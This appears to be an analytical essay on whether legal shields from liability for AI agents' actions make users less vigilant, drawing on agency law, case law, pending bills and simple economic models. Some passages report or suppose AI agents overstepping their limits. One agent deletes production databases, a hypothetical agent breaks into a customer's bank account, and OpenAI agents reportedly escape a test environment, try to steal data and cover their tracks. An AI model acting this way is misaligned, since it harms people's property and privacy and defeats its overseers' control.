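# Does Shielding Users from Liability for Delegated AI Actions Erode Their Vigilance?

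## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a company database, without a human performing each step. The person or firm that delegates the task may be legally liable for what the agent does. A liability shield spares that person or firm some or all of the legal consequences. It can take the form of immunity granted by a legislature, a vendor's promise to reimburse losses, or insurance. Whether such a shield makes people watch their agents less closely is partly a question for economists, who study how people behave when someone else bears a loss, and partly for psychologists, who study how people behave when they use machines that seldom fail.

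A phone company lets an AI agent change addresses, issue refunds and close lines at customers' request. An employee reviews these edits and reverses the wrong ones. The company then learns that it will no longer have to pay for the agent's mistakes. The agent still makes mistakes as often as before, and the employee has the same tools and workload. The question is whether the employee will review the edits less carefully, and whether more customers will end up with a wrong bill or a disconnected line.

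The employee may never hear about the change, but the company's managers will, and they may then cut the hours set aside for review or stop asking why an error got through. By contrast, a self-employed bookkeeper who checks her own agent's work knows that she is covered. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one such policy, which the insurer Cowbell introduced in November 2026 for American businesses whose agents act on their behalf. One of the insurer's own scenarios is a bookkeeping agent that applies outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without human review.

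### Who delegates, who acts and who watches

The *principal*, or user, is the person or firm that gives an AI agent a task to carry out on its behalf. The term comes from agency law, in which an agent carries out a principal's instruction, the result binds the principal, and the agent owes the principal loyalty (*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026). AI agents fit this scheme badly in places. The same survey reports the legal scholar Kolt's argument that it is hard to establish what an AI agent knew or how far its authority extended, and that the rewards and penalties that keep a human agent in line may not work on software. If penalties do not work on the agent, any deterrent has to act on the developer or the principal. American law has not settled which, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an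 agent causes damage.

In the phone company's case, the company is the principal, but an employee does the watching. This sustained checking of an automated system is called *vigilance*. Researchers measure it by glances, checks made or errors caught, and these measures can give different results. For example, an employee who opens every edit but reads none of them has a perfect record of checks made but can't catch errors in the edits.

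Whether a user is vigilant also depends on how much checking is enough. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) treats vigilance as the absence of complacency, but reports that complacency has no agreed definition. Under its working definition, a person is complacent when they monitor automation less often than would be best and performance visibly suffers. If an agent makes only trivial edits, reading one in fifty might be the right amount, and an employee who does so would not be complacent.

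### Who still pays, and whom the state can still punish

Liability shields differ in which consequences they leave in place. The table shows each shield in its pure form, using the example of an agent that wrongly cuts off a customer, who then loses money.

| Shield | Who pays the customer | Can the state still punish the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal immunity | The user | No, for the offences that the immunity covers |
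| Civil immunity | Nobody, unless the developer or someone else is liable | Yes |
| Damages cap | The user up to the cap; the customer absorbs the rest | Yes |
| Vendor indemnity | The user, who then recovers the money from the vendor | Yes |
| Insurance | The insurer, above any deductible and up to the policy's limit | Yes, though some policies pay fines where the law allows |

The United Kingdom has granted users of self-driving cars criminal immunity, which does not block civil claims. Civil immunity would block those claims but not prosecution, and proposals rarely grant it in full. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, would make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. It exempts deployers and end users from this new liability but leaves ordinary negligence law in place, so a customer could still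 sue a company that had let its reviewers stop paying attention.

The effect of an immunity also depends on whom it protects. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would shield developers. According to BillTrack50's summary, its immunity applies only when a "learned professional" such as a lawyer or doctor uses the AI, and it does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. If anything, the bill would leave the professional more exposed, since there would be one fewer party to share liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, describes immunity as a "carrot" that lawmakers offer in exchange for something, and ordinary liability as a "stick". A legislature could likewise offer users immunity in exchange for evidence that they checked the AI's work.

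A liability cap resembles the limited liability of shareholders, who can usually lose no more than they invested. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes creating companies to hold AI agents and giving the companies' human owners limited liability. It adds that existing doctrines would still make those owners personally liable in some cases.

An indemnity protects a deployer only to the extent that the party giving it can pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, another American bill, a court could hold a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the deployer could then seek repayment of the developer's share of the damages. That right would reassure few deployers if the developer were insolvent.

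The closest thing to an indemnity for ordinary consumers is a promise from a card issuer. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express says that it will in future cover charges caused by the errors of AI agents registered with it. Coverage will be limited to purchases that depart from an intention the cardholder confirmed beforehand. The cardholder must first try to return the goods, and a vague instruction such as "best" may not qualify. These terms reward careful instructions rather than careful monitoring. In the company's first integration with an agent, ChatGPT Wallet, the user can review the final cart and must confirm each purchase before checkout, according to Apetrei (2026) in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*. A user could still confirm a purchase without reading the cart.

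Insurance offers the broadest protection because it can also cover the user's own losses. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. Immunity from customers' claims does not restore a firm's own data, so a firm with that immunity still has a strong reason to watch an agent that can delete things. Cowbell's policy, by contrast, covers both the business's losses and claims by others, and it pays when the human check fails and an agent acts without a required approval.

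The table does not cover *accountability*, the expectation of having to answer to someone for one's decisions. The phone company may owe its customers nothing while the reviewer still has to explain missed errors to a manager. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, expect accountability to make people more attentive, but warn that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

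### Complacency and moral hazard

Suppose that a month after the shield takes effect, the logs show the employee opening fewer edits and spending less time on each. Two different things could explain this change.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. According to Baker's *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (1996), fire insurers coined the term in the nineteenth century to describe a mix of bad character and temptation. The standard economic account, given in Parra and Winter's *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (2023), doesn't depend on bad character. An insured person bears the whole burden of a precaution but receives only part of its benefit, and so takes too little of it. An insurer could prevent this by writing the right amount of care into the contract if it could observe that care. Parra and Winter give the example of car insurance,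 where no policy specifies how attentive the driver must be. Similarly, a policy for the phone company could require a reviewer to open every edit but could hardly require the reviewer to think about them.

The other is *automation complacency*, a drop in monitoring caused by a system's usual reliability, whoever bears the loss. After weeks of correct edits, the employee skims. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other work is rational when a system performs well, and that if nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The related term *automation bias* means accepting an automated output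 without adequate checking, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found something similar in an online fact-checking experiment, where participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That trigger is unrelated to who bears the loss from an error.

The logs alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the two effects should follow different patterns. Moral hazard should appear as soon as users learn of the shield, even with a new agent that nobody has reason to trust, and it should go away if users have to bear the loss again. Complacency should build up over a run of clean edits and shrink after a conspicuous failure, even if the law stays the same.

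The usual remedy for moral hazard is to leave part of the loss with the person who can prevent it, but the best way to do that depends on what care achieves. Parra and Winter show that if care affects only the likelihood of an accident, the ideal contract has a plain deductible, where the insured pays the first part of any loss. If care affects only the size of the loss, the ideal contract covers small losses in full and large ones in part. A reviewer who approves edits before they take effect mostly changes the likelihood of a loss, while one who reverses them afterwards mostly changes its size, so a deductible is not automatically the right remedy.

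None of this does much for an employee who sincerely believes that the agent does not make mistakes. Possible remedies for complacency are changes to the work itself, such as fewer competing tasks, or training in which people see the system's errors before they have to catch real ones, which Sterz and colleagues recommend. Adding liability may even be a mistake. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a manufacturer who chooses how accurate an AI is and a user who chooses how hard to check it. They find that full user liability is best when users are unbiased, but that when users overestimate the AI, moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can be better, partly because it may lead users to check more. This result holds only under some conditions of the model, but it shows that treating every lapse of attention as moral hazard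 could backfire.

Moral hazard and complacency can also occur together in one firm. The shield might lead the phone company's managers to double the employee's queue, which is moral hazard. The fuller queue would then cause complacency in an employee who knows nothing about the shield. The shield may also do very little. Baker argues that economists exaggerate how strongly real insurance changes behaviour, and nobody can work out the size of the effect from the theory.

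### The comparison that would settle it

An ideal experiment would compare the same people supervising the same agent on the same task, with and without the shield. The experimenter would assign the shield at random and make sure that participants understood it. The experimenter would also hide *seeded errors*, which are known faults, among the agent's outputs and measure how many each reviewer catches. The trial would have to run long enough for everyone to get used to a reliable agent, since a shield might matter only after habit has set in, or only before. Some trials should assign the shield to whole firms and let managers rearrange the work, because a firm's response may matter more than a reviewer's.

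Most of the available evidence does not test this question directly. Research on pilots and drivers examines how people monitor machines, but usually doesn't vary who is liable. Accountability experiments vary whether people must justify themselves, not who pays for harm. Changes in liability law do vary who pays, but they mostly affect people who do the work themselves rather than supervise a machine.

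Automated cars are a closer parallel to delegated AI actions. Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, and the person inside may look away but must take over when the car issues a *takeover request*. Some laws shield the Level 3 user from blame while the car is driving. Comparing users' attention at the two levels would not isolate the effect of this shield, because the car's capabilities and the permission to look away also differ. Someone who watches a film in a Level 3 car, for example, may be doing what the law allows.

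### Does checking fall, and does harm rise?

People who object to shields tend to run these two questions together. For the phone company, expected harm is roughly

$$H = N \times p \times (1 - c) \times L$$

where $N$ is the number of edits the agent makes, $p$ the share that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong edits that the reviewer catches in time, and $L$ the average loss from an edit that slips through. Vigilance enters only through $c$, and $c$ is itself a product: the share of wrong edits that the reviewer examines, times the share of those that the reviewer recognises as wrong and can still undo.

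If that last share is close to zero, users can all but stop checking with hardly any effect on harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses the worry that a human overseer becomes a "liability sponge", absorbing the blame for failures that nobody in that role could realistically prevent. *How to Count AIs* argues that holding users liable for harms they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. Checking can also come too late to prevent harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that review after the fact may not be enough for irreversible actions, such as changes to production databases. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning, however carefully, can do little about a database that the agent deleted overnight.

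A shield can also change the other terms. Parra and Winter note that liability rules affect how much people engage in a risky activity as well as how carefully they do it. A company that no longer pays for mistakes may hand over more accounts, which raises $N$. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaces, customers could be better off even with a less vigilant reviewer. But the company might equally buy a cheaper, less accurate agent, which would raise $p$. Insurance could lower $p$ instead. Cowbell's underwriters look at how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC, a start-up that audits and insures AI agents, bases its prices on how safe the system is. An insured firm might therefore end up with a better agent and a less vigilant reviewer, and whether its customers gain or lose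 would depend on which change is larger.

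## Establish what users answer for when an AI agent acts

A shield can only remove liability that the user would otherwise have, and the user of an AI agent is sometimes liable for less than one might expect. Suppose the phone company's agent promises one customer a refund that the company does not offer, and closes another customer's line by mistake. Whether the company must honour the promise depends mainly on whether it authorised the agent to make it. A court could hold the company liable for the closed line either as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, or because the company chose, instructed or supervised the agent carelessly. How closely the reviewer watched is central to whether the company was careless, but matters little to whether it is bound by the promise or liable as an employer would be.

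### Did the user authorise the act?

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A human agent has *actual authority* for an act if the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it, based on what the principal has said or done. The agent has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes the agent has permission because of something the principal said or did. So a clerk at the refund desk can bind the phone company to a refund that her manager had privately told her not to give. If she had neither kind of authority, the company can usually refuse to honor her promise.

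Software does not fit this scheme. The *Restatement* limits the word "person" to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe duties. A program can do neither, and it cannot legally consent or hold reasonable beliefs for a court to examine. A comment in the *Restatement* therefore classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. This can leave the user worse off than an employer, who can argue that a clerk exceeded her authority, because that argument does not make sense for a tool.

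The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, treats contracts similarly. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did or the terms they reached. A user who never looks at an agent's purchases can therefore be bound just like one who reads every order. Ordinary law still governs the content of the contract, so a user could plead mistake if, for example, the seller knew the agent had misread a price. In their comments, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts to adapt the law to them.

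The same Act lets an individual escape the consequences of some mistakes made while dealing with somebody else's program. It would help a customer who mistypes a number into the phone company's system, but not the phone company when its own agent gets the number wrong.

US card law may offer little protection to consumers whose AI agent buys the wrong thing. The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but use is unauthorised only if another person used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Someone who gave an agent the card details and received the wrong shoes would have trouble meeting that definition. In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases the customer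 did not want. He thinks nobody would trust the system otherwise. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would give people a right to delegate their online dealings to software, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

### What the Air Canada case decided

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. The chatbot also linked to a page that said travellers could not apply after the journey. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

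In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that the customer reasonably relied on what it told him. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. People often cite the case as proof that a company is bound by whatever its AI promises, but the decision is narrower, because the tribunal did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract or treat the chatbot as an employee.

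Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that idea "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was simply part of the website. Accounts of the case, including Schneier's, often attribute the tribunal's interpretation to Air Canada.

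The tribunal said surprisingly little about checking the chatbot, and did not discuss how often the airline tested it or who reviewed its answers. It found a lack of reasonable care largely because the airline could not explain why customers should trust one page over another, or why they should have to double-check. A company with good records of its testing might have done better. A good contract might also have helped, since Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced the relevant part. An employee represented the airline and Moffatt had no lawyer, so the case is unlikely to settle much outside that tribunal.

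### Does the user pay as an employer would?

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for a wrong an employee commits in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. If it applied to AI agents, the phone company would owe compensation for a line the agent wrongly closed, even if the company's reviewer had done everything right.

Vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, but software owes nobody a duty of care. To extend the doctrine to AI agents, a court has to ask how it would have judged a human who did the same thing. This is fairly easy when an agent closes the wrong customer's line, because a clerk who confused two customers would be careless. It is harder when the agent makes an error that no clerk would make, because there is no ordinary standard of competence to compare it with.

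Schneier still argues for the analogy. A company that hired human writers would have to answer for their inaccuracies, so a company that uses AI for the same work should too. Otherwise a business could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. As far as incentives go, this is a good argument for what the law should be, but it is not evidence that courts have accepted the analogy.

A German court has come close to the same result in a different way. On 28 May 2026 (some press accounts say June), the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google. In Google's AI Overviews, which appear with search results, a summary had confused the publishers with unrelated companies and linked them to subscription traps and other dubious practices.

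German law distinguishes a person who directly interferes with someone's rights from one who only contributes to the interference. Google argued that it was only a contributor, like an ordinary search engine, and so had to act only when someone reported an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overview answered the query in its own words and structure and included claims that none of the linked pages made. It attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Fault was irrelevant to the injunction, though it would normally matter to a claim for damages.

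Google also argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if others could disprove it by further research, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This argument concerns members of the public who read the output, not principals who delegate a task, so the ruling does not mean that a principal's checking is irrelevant. The court observed that Google could have compared the overview with its sources and had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. It left open whether a duty to check might begin only with such a complaint.

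Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reads the decision as making any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public responsible for what the system says. That reading may be too broad for the phone company, because Google both built and deployed its AI, and the court relied partly on Google's control of the algorithms. A company that licenses an agent can choose its tasks and permissions but usually cannot alter the underlying model. The legal position may also change on appeal. Google announced in June that it would challenge the ruling, according to Xpert.Digital (2026), and Vetrugno reports that a related case from Hamm has permission to go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

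### Was the user careless?

Under negligence law, courts don't have to decide what an AI agent is, because they judge the user's own conduct. The *Restatement* makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Ordinary negligence law produces much the same result when the "agent" is a tool. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, for example, summarises the state's general rule as making everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

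The phone company might be careless before the agent does anything, for example by buying a product known to confuse accounts or by letting the agent close lines without asking for confirmation. Having a diligent reviewer would not necessarily excuse either choice. If the company chose and configured the agent sensibly, a court then has to decide how much supervision was reasonable.

One way to decide is the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that under this test, a person is negligent only if the precaution they skipped would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose that reading one of the agent's edits costs a company 50 cents, one edit in 500 is wrong, and the reviewer catches four errors in five. If a wrong address costs a customer $100 on average, reading an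 address change prevents 16 cents of expected harm, and the company can reasonably skip it. If a wrongly closed line costs $2,000, reading a closure prevents $3.20 of expected harm, and skipping it looks negligent. The company could therefore owe close attention to some of the agent's acts and hardly any to others.

The customer must also prove that better supervision would have prevented the loss, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. If careful reviewers catch only 40% of errors of a given type, a customer may lose the case even though nobody reviewed the edit, because the company can argue that a reviewer would probably have missed the error. Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice, where some courts award damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. In this example, a customer who lost $2,000 would receive 40% of it, or $800.

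What users answer for also depends on how much they knew. Herbosch thinks that a doctor who uses an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate should share responsibility with the developer, and that users should be more accountable the better able they are to make an informed decision about using the system. On this view, the phone company, which can read test results and its own logs, has more to answer for than a customer who bought a home assistant. Developers' warnings would also make users more accountable, if users could understand them.

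Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted by AB 316 and in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents it as a simple guardrail. That is about right, because the section does not make users strictly liable and expressly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The phone company could no longer plead that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, that the vendor was to blame, or that its supervision was reasonable.

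### When every test comes out in the user's favour

Suppose the company asks its agent to chase an unpaid bill, and the agent guesses the customer's bank password and logs in to her account to see whether she can pay. A human clerk who did this would probably be committing a crime. But a prosecutor cannot charge the agent, because it is not a person, and the company never intended the break-in. If the company chose a reputable agent, gave it sensible instructions and monitored it reasonably, the company was not negligent either. It would be vicariously liable only if a court accepted the analogy between the agent and an employee.

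Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns of this sort of case, in which an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it and existing law might leave nobody to answer for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports his remark and adds that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Senators at the hearing discussed an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it was both user and developer.

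Herbosch argues the other side most clearly. He says that today's agents resemble ordinary products, that developers can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that product liability can hold them to account. Negligence law can deal with users who know the risks and act recklessly. His longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI error with problems courts already handle in medical cases.

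Herbosch concedes more in this reply than its title suggests. American courts hold manufacturers strictly liable for manufacturing defects but mostly judge defective designs by a test closer to negligence. An error that comes from training usually counts as a design problem. Herbosch wants courts to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Without that change, he writes, existing law gives too little incentive for safety. He is also concerned with compensation, whereas Weil's example includes conduct that would be criminal. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how much reform the gap requires. Neither position implies that a user who behaved reasonably pays today. Under Herbosch's proposal, the developer would pay more often, and negligence law would still determine the user's incentive to check.

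### Would the American proposals relieve users?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". His statement is about developers, and it includes no promise of relief for users and no account of who pays when a business gives a sound model a reckless task.

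Senator Josh Hawley also wants liability, but through new legislation, which puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill he announced with Senator Chris Murphy on 1 October would amend the hacking law that Stanciuc describes. News reports differ on whom it covers. Stanciuc mentions only developers, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that both operators and developers would face criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), says operators would be liable for knowing or reckless conduct, and developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

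The bill would thus add to users' liability, though perhaps not by much. A company that ignored repeated warnings about its agent might count as reckless, but one whose reviewer missed a single odd log entry probably would not. Users' liability for ordinary inattention would stay about the same.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers. (CLAIM stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service.) Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither account mentions an immunity for users. The draft could still take some pressure off users, since an injured customer who doesn't have to prove that the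 developer was careless has less reason to investigate how the phone company supervised its agent. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which targets frontier developers, would have a similar effect, but only for catastrophic harm. It also bars those developers from arguing in their defense that a model acted on its own.

Of the bills before Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 comes closest to relieving users of liability. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent, unless the deployer had misused the system or modified it without permission. How much this rewards vigilance would depend on whether courts treat a failure to supervise as misuse. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI, including terms between a deployer and its customers, according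 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Under the bill, the phone company might get out of a lawsuit more easily but have more trouble limiting its liability by contract.

The Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on deployers as well as developers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026), which would add to what users owe. Another Senate draft combines a duty of care for AI firms with a power to override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its final wording, however, that power might revive the defence that California abolished.

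### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if they cannot prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

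The directive adds liability for manufacturers but does not grant users immunity. Victims can still bring negligence claims against a user under national law, and a user who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. Still, users may benefit indirectly. If a defect and a user's carelessness together injure someone else, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation. The victim can then sue the manufacturer instead of the user, although national law may allow the manufacturer to recover a share from the user.

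The directive will have little effect on office work. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim under it. It therefore doesn't help a customer who receives a wrong bill or a firm whose own agent deletes its production database. These victims depend on contract and national fault rules, without the presumption of causality that the EU considered for fault claims over AI but, as Herbosch notes, never adopted.

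### The shields users already have

Some of these protections apply no matter how little the user checks, while others apply only if the user takes care. The table sorts them by legal basis. It includes gaps in the law, because a user who cannot lose a lawsuit is shielded even if no legislature intended this.

| Basis | Shield | What it spares the user | Would the user lose it by not checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
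| Statute | Criminal immunity enacted in the UK for users of self-driving cars | Prosecution for the way the car drives itself | Not while the car is driving itself |
| Statute | US cap on unauthorised credit card use | Everything above $50 | No, but an agent with the cardholder's permission will rarely qualify |
| Statute | Limited liability of a company's owners | Claims on the owners' personal assets | Sometimes, as owners answer for their own carelessness |
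| Contract | Limits in the terms that customers accept | Some or all of a customer's claim | Depends on the terms; many courts refuse to excuse gross negligence |
| Contract | Indemnity from the agent's vendor | The final cost, if the vendor can pay | Depends on the terms |
| Insurance | Cover for agents' errors, such as Cowbell's | Losses between the deductible and the policy limit | Often not; Cowbell's policy pays even when the human check fails |
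| Gap in the law | No liability without negligence, where courts reject vicarious liability | Compensation for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented | Yes, if checking was reasonable and would have prevented the harm |
| Gap in the law | Need to prove that better checking would have helped | Claims over errors that reviewers usually miss | No |
| Gap in the law | Need to prove intent under US hacking law | Prosecution for a break-in that the user did not intend | No; the Hawley–Murphy bill would change this for reckless users |

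## Work out when liability can change how much a user checks

A company that no longer has to pay for its agent's errors will check the agent's work less only if it was checking to avoid paying. A simple model shows when that is likely.

Let $c$ be what it costs the user, in time and wages, to check one of the agent's actions. The agent gets an action wrong with probability $p$, a check catches a fraction $d$ of the errors, and each error that slips through does harm worth $H$. The user bears a share $s$ of that harm, counting damages and anything else the error costs them. Users who care only about their own costs will check when

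$$s \times p \times d \times H \ge c$$

The product $p \times d \times H$ is the harm that one check prevents on average, and $s$, which a shield lowers, is the share of that harm the user would bear without the check. If $s$ is 1, the condition for checking is the Learned Hand test, so self-interested users check whenever a court applying that test would call it negligent not to.

Suppose a proper check at the phone company means opening the customer's file, which takes $2 of the reviewer's time. One edit in 100 is wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each error that gets through does $1,000 of harm. A check then prevents $8 of harm on average, so the company will keep checking unless its share of the harm falls below 25%. An indemnity that covered half of the company's losses would not change that. One that covered 80% would end the checking, saving the company $2 of reviewer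 time per edit but allowing an average of $8 more harm.

If the agent improves until only one edit in 500 is wrong, a check costs $2 and prevents an average of $1.60 of harm. Even a fully liable company would skip it, and skipping it is also cheaper for society. A researcher who measured checking at this company before and after a liability shield would find no change. That wouldn't show that shields are harmless, because the company wasn't checking before the shield either.

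### The band in which a shield matters

A shield changes behaviour only if the check is worth making at full liability but not at the reduced share. If the shield leaves the user with 10% of the harm and a check costs $2, it can change behaviour only for checks that prevent at least $2 but less than $20 of harm. If each error does $1,000 of harm, that range corresponds to error rates between 0.25% and 2.5%.

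| Error rate | Harm per error | Harm one check prevents | Fully liable user | User who bears 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,000 | $24 | Checks | Checks |
| 1% | $1,000 | $8 | Checks | Does not check |
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $1.60 | Does not check | Does not check |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | $16 | Checks | Does not check |

Skipping a check does much more damage near the top of the band, where the user saves $2 by letting through almost $20 of harm, than near the bottom, where the check was barely worth making. A company that can tell risky edits from trivial ones would drop the checks on address changes first and those on line closures last, so a mild shield might do little damage even where it reduces checking. The band also moves as agents improve. Fewer errors make each check less valuable, but people tend to give better agents bigger jobs, which raises the harm from each error.

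De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find a similar band in a richer model. An expert, such as a doctor, asks an AI whether to go ahead with a risky treatment, and can pay to verify a favourable answer. If the AI is too unreliable, the doctor chooses the safe treatment whatever it recommends, so verifying is pointless. If it is very reliable, she follows it unchecked. She verifies only when its reliability is between these levels. With the numbers from one of their illustrations, their formulas imply that a fully liable doctor verifies when the AI's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. (An unreliable answer in the model is a coin toss, so an AI with 89% reliability is right about 95% of the time.) If the developer bears the liability instead, the same doctor never verifies.

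Unlike the user in the simple inequality, this expert can decline the risky activity. As a result, at some levels of reliability, an expert who is shielded but worried about her reputation checks *more* than a liable one. The shield leads her to choose a risky treatment that the liable expert would refuse, and she then verifies the answer to protect her reputation. So if users check more after a shield takes effect, it may be because they have started delegating things they should not.

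In the model, keeping users liable also removes the developer's incentive to invest in accuracy. Users cannot see how much the developer has spent on accuracy, so they will not pay extra for it, and a developer that owes no damages spends nothing. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is worthwhile only when it gets people to check. Once the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it, they would make the developer liable, so the best rule for an agent in 2026 could be wrong for its successor.

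### Users who cannot pay

The self-employed bookkeeper's agent makes a mistake in one tax return in 500. Each mistake costs a client $10,000, so a check prevents $16 of harm on average, well above its $2 cost. Although the law makes her fully liable, a court could take at most $1,000 from her, a tenth of the harm. The check is therefore worth only $1.60 to her, so she skips it.

Economists call people in this position *judgment-proof*. Their poverty limits what they can be made to pay, as a damages cap would. They already check too little, and adding or abolishing a formal shield would not change how much they check. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) describes one remedy, proposed by Hay and Spier, in which the manufacturer pays whatever an insolvent user cannot. This would compensate the client and give the manufacturer a reason to improve the product, but it would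 not give the bookkeeper a new reason to check.

### What a shielded user still has to lose

The user's share of the loss rarely falls to zero. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, expect liability to burden even a fully insured firm, because lawsuits take up employees' time and damage the firm's reputation. Immunity goes further than insurance because it can prevent the lawsuit, but the firm's reputation still suffers if customers find out what happened.

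At an error rate of 1%, the phone company will keep checking if each error costs the company itself at least $250. It could easily lose that much when a customer leaves in anger over a closed line, but it loses nothing when a customer never learns why her bills went to the wrong address. Reputation therefore substitutes better for liability when errors are easy to notice and customers can go elsewhere.

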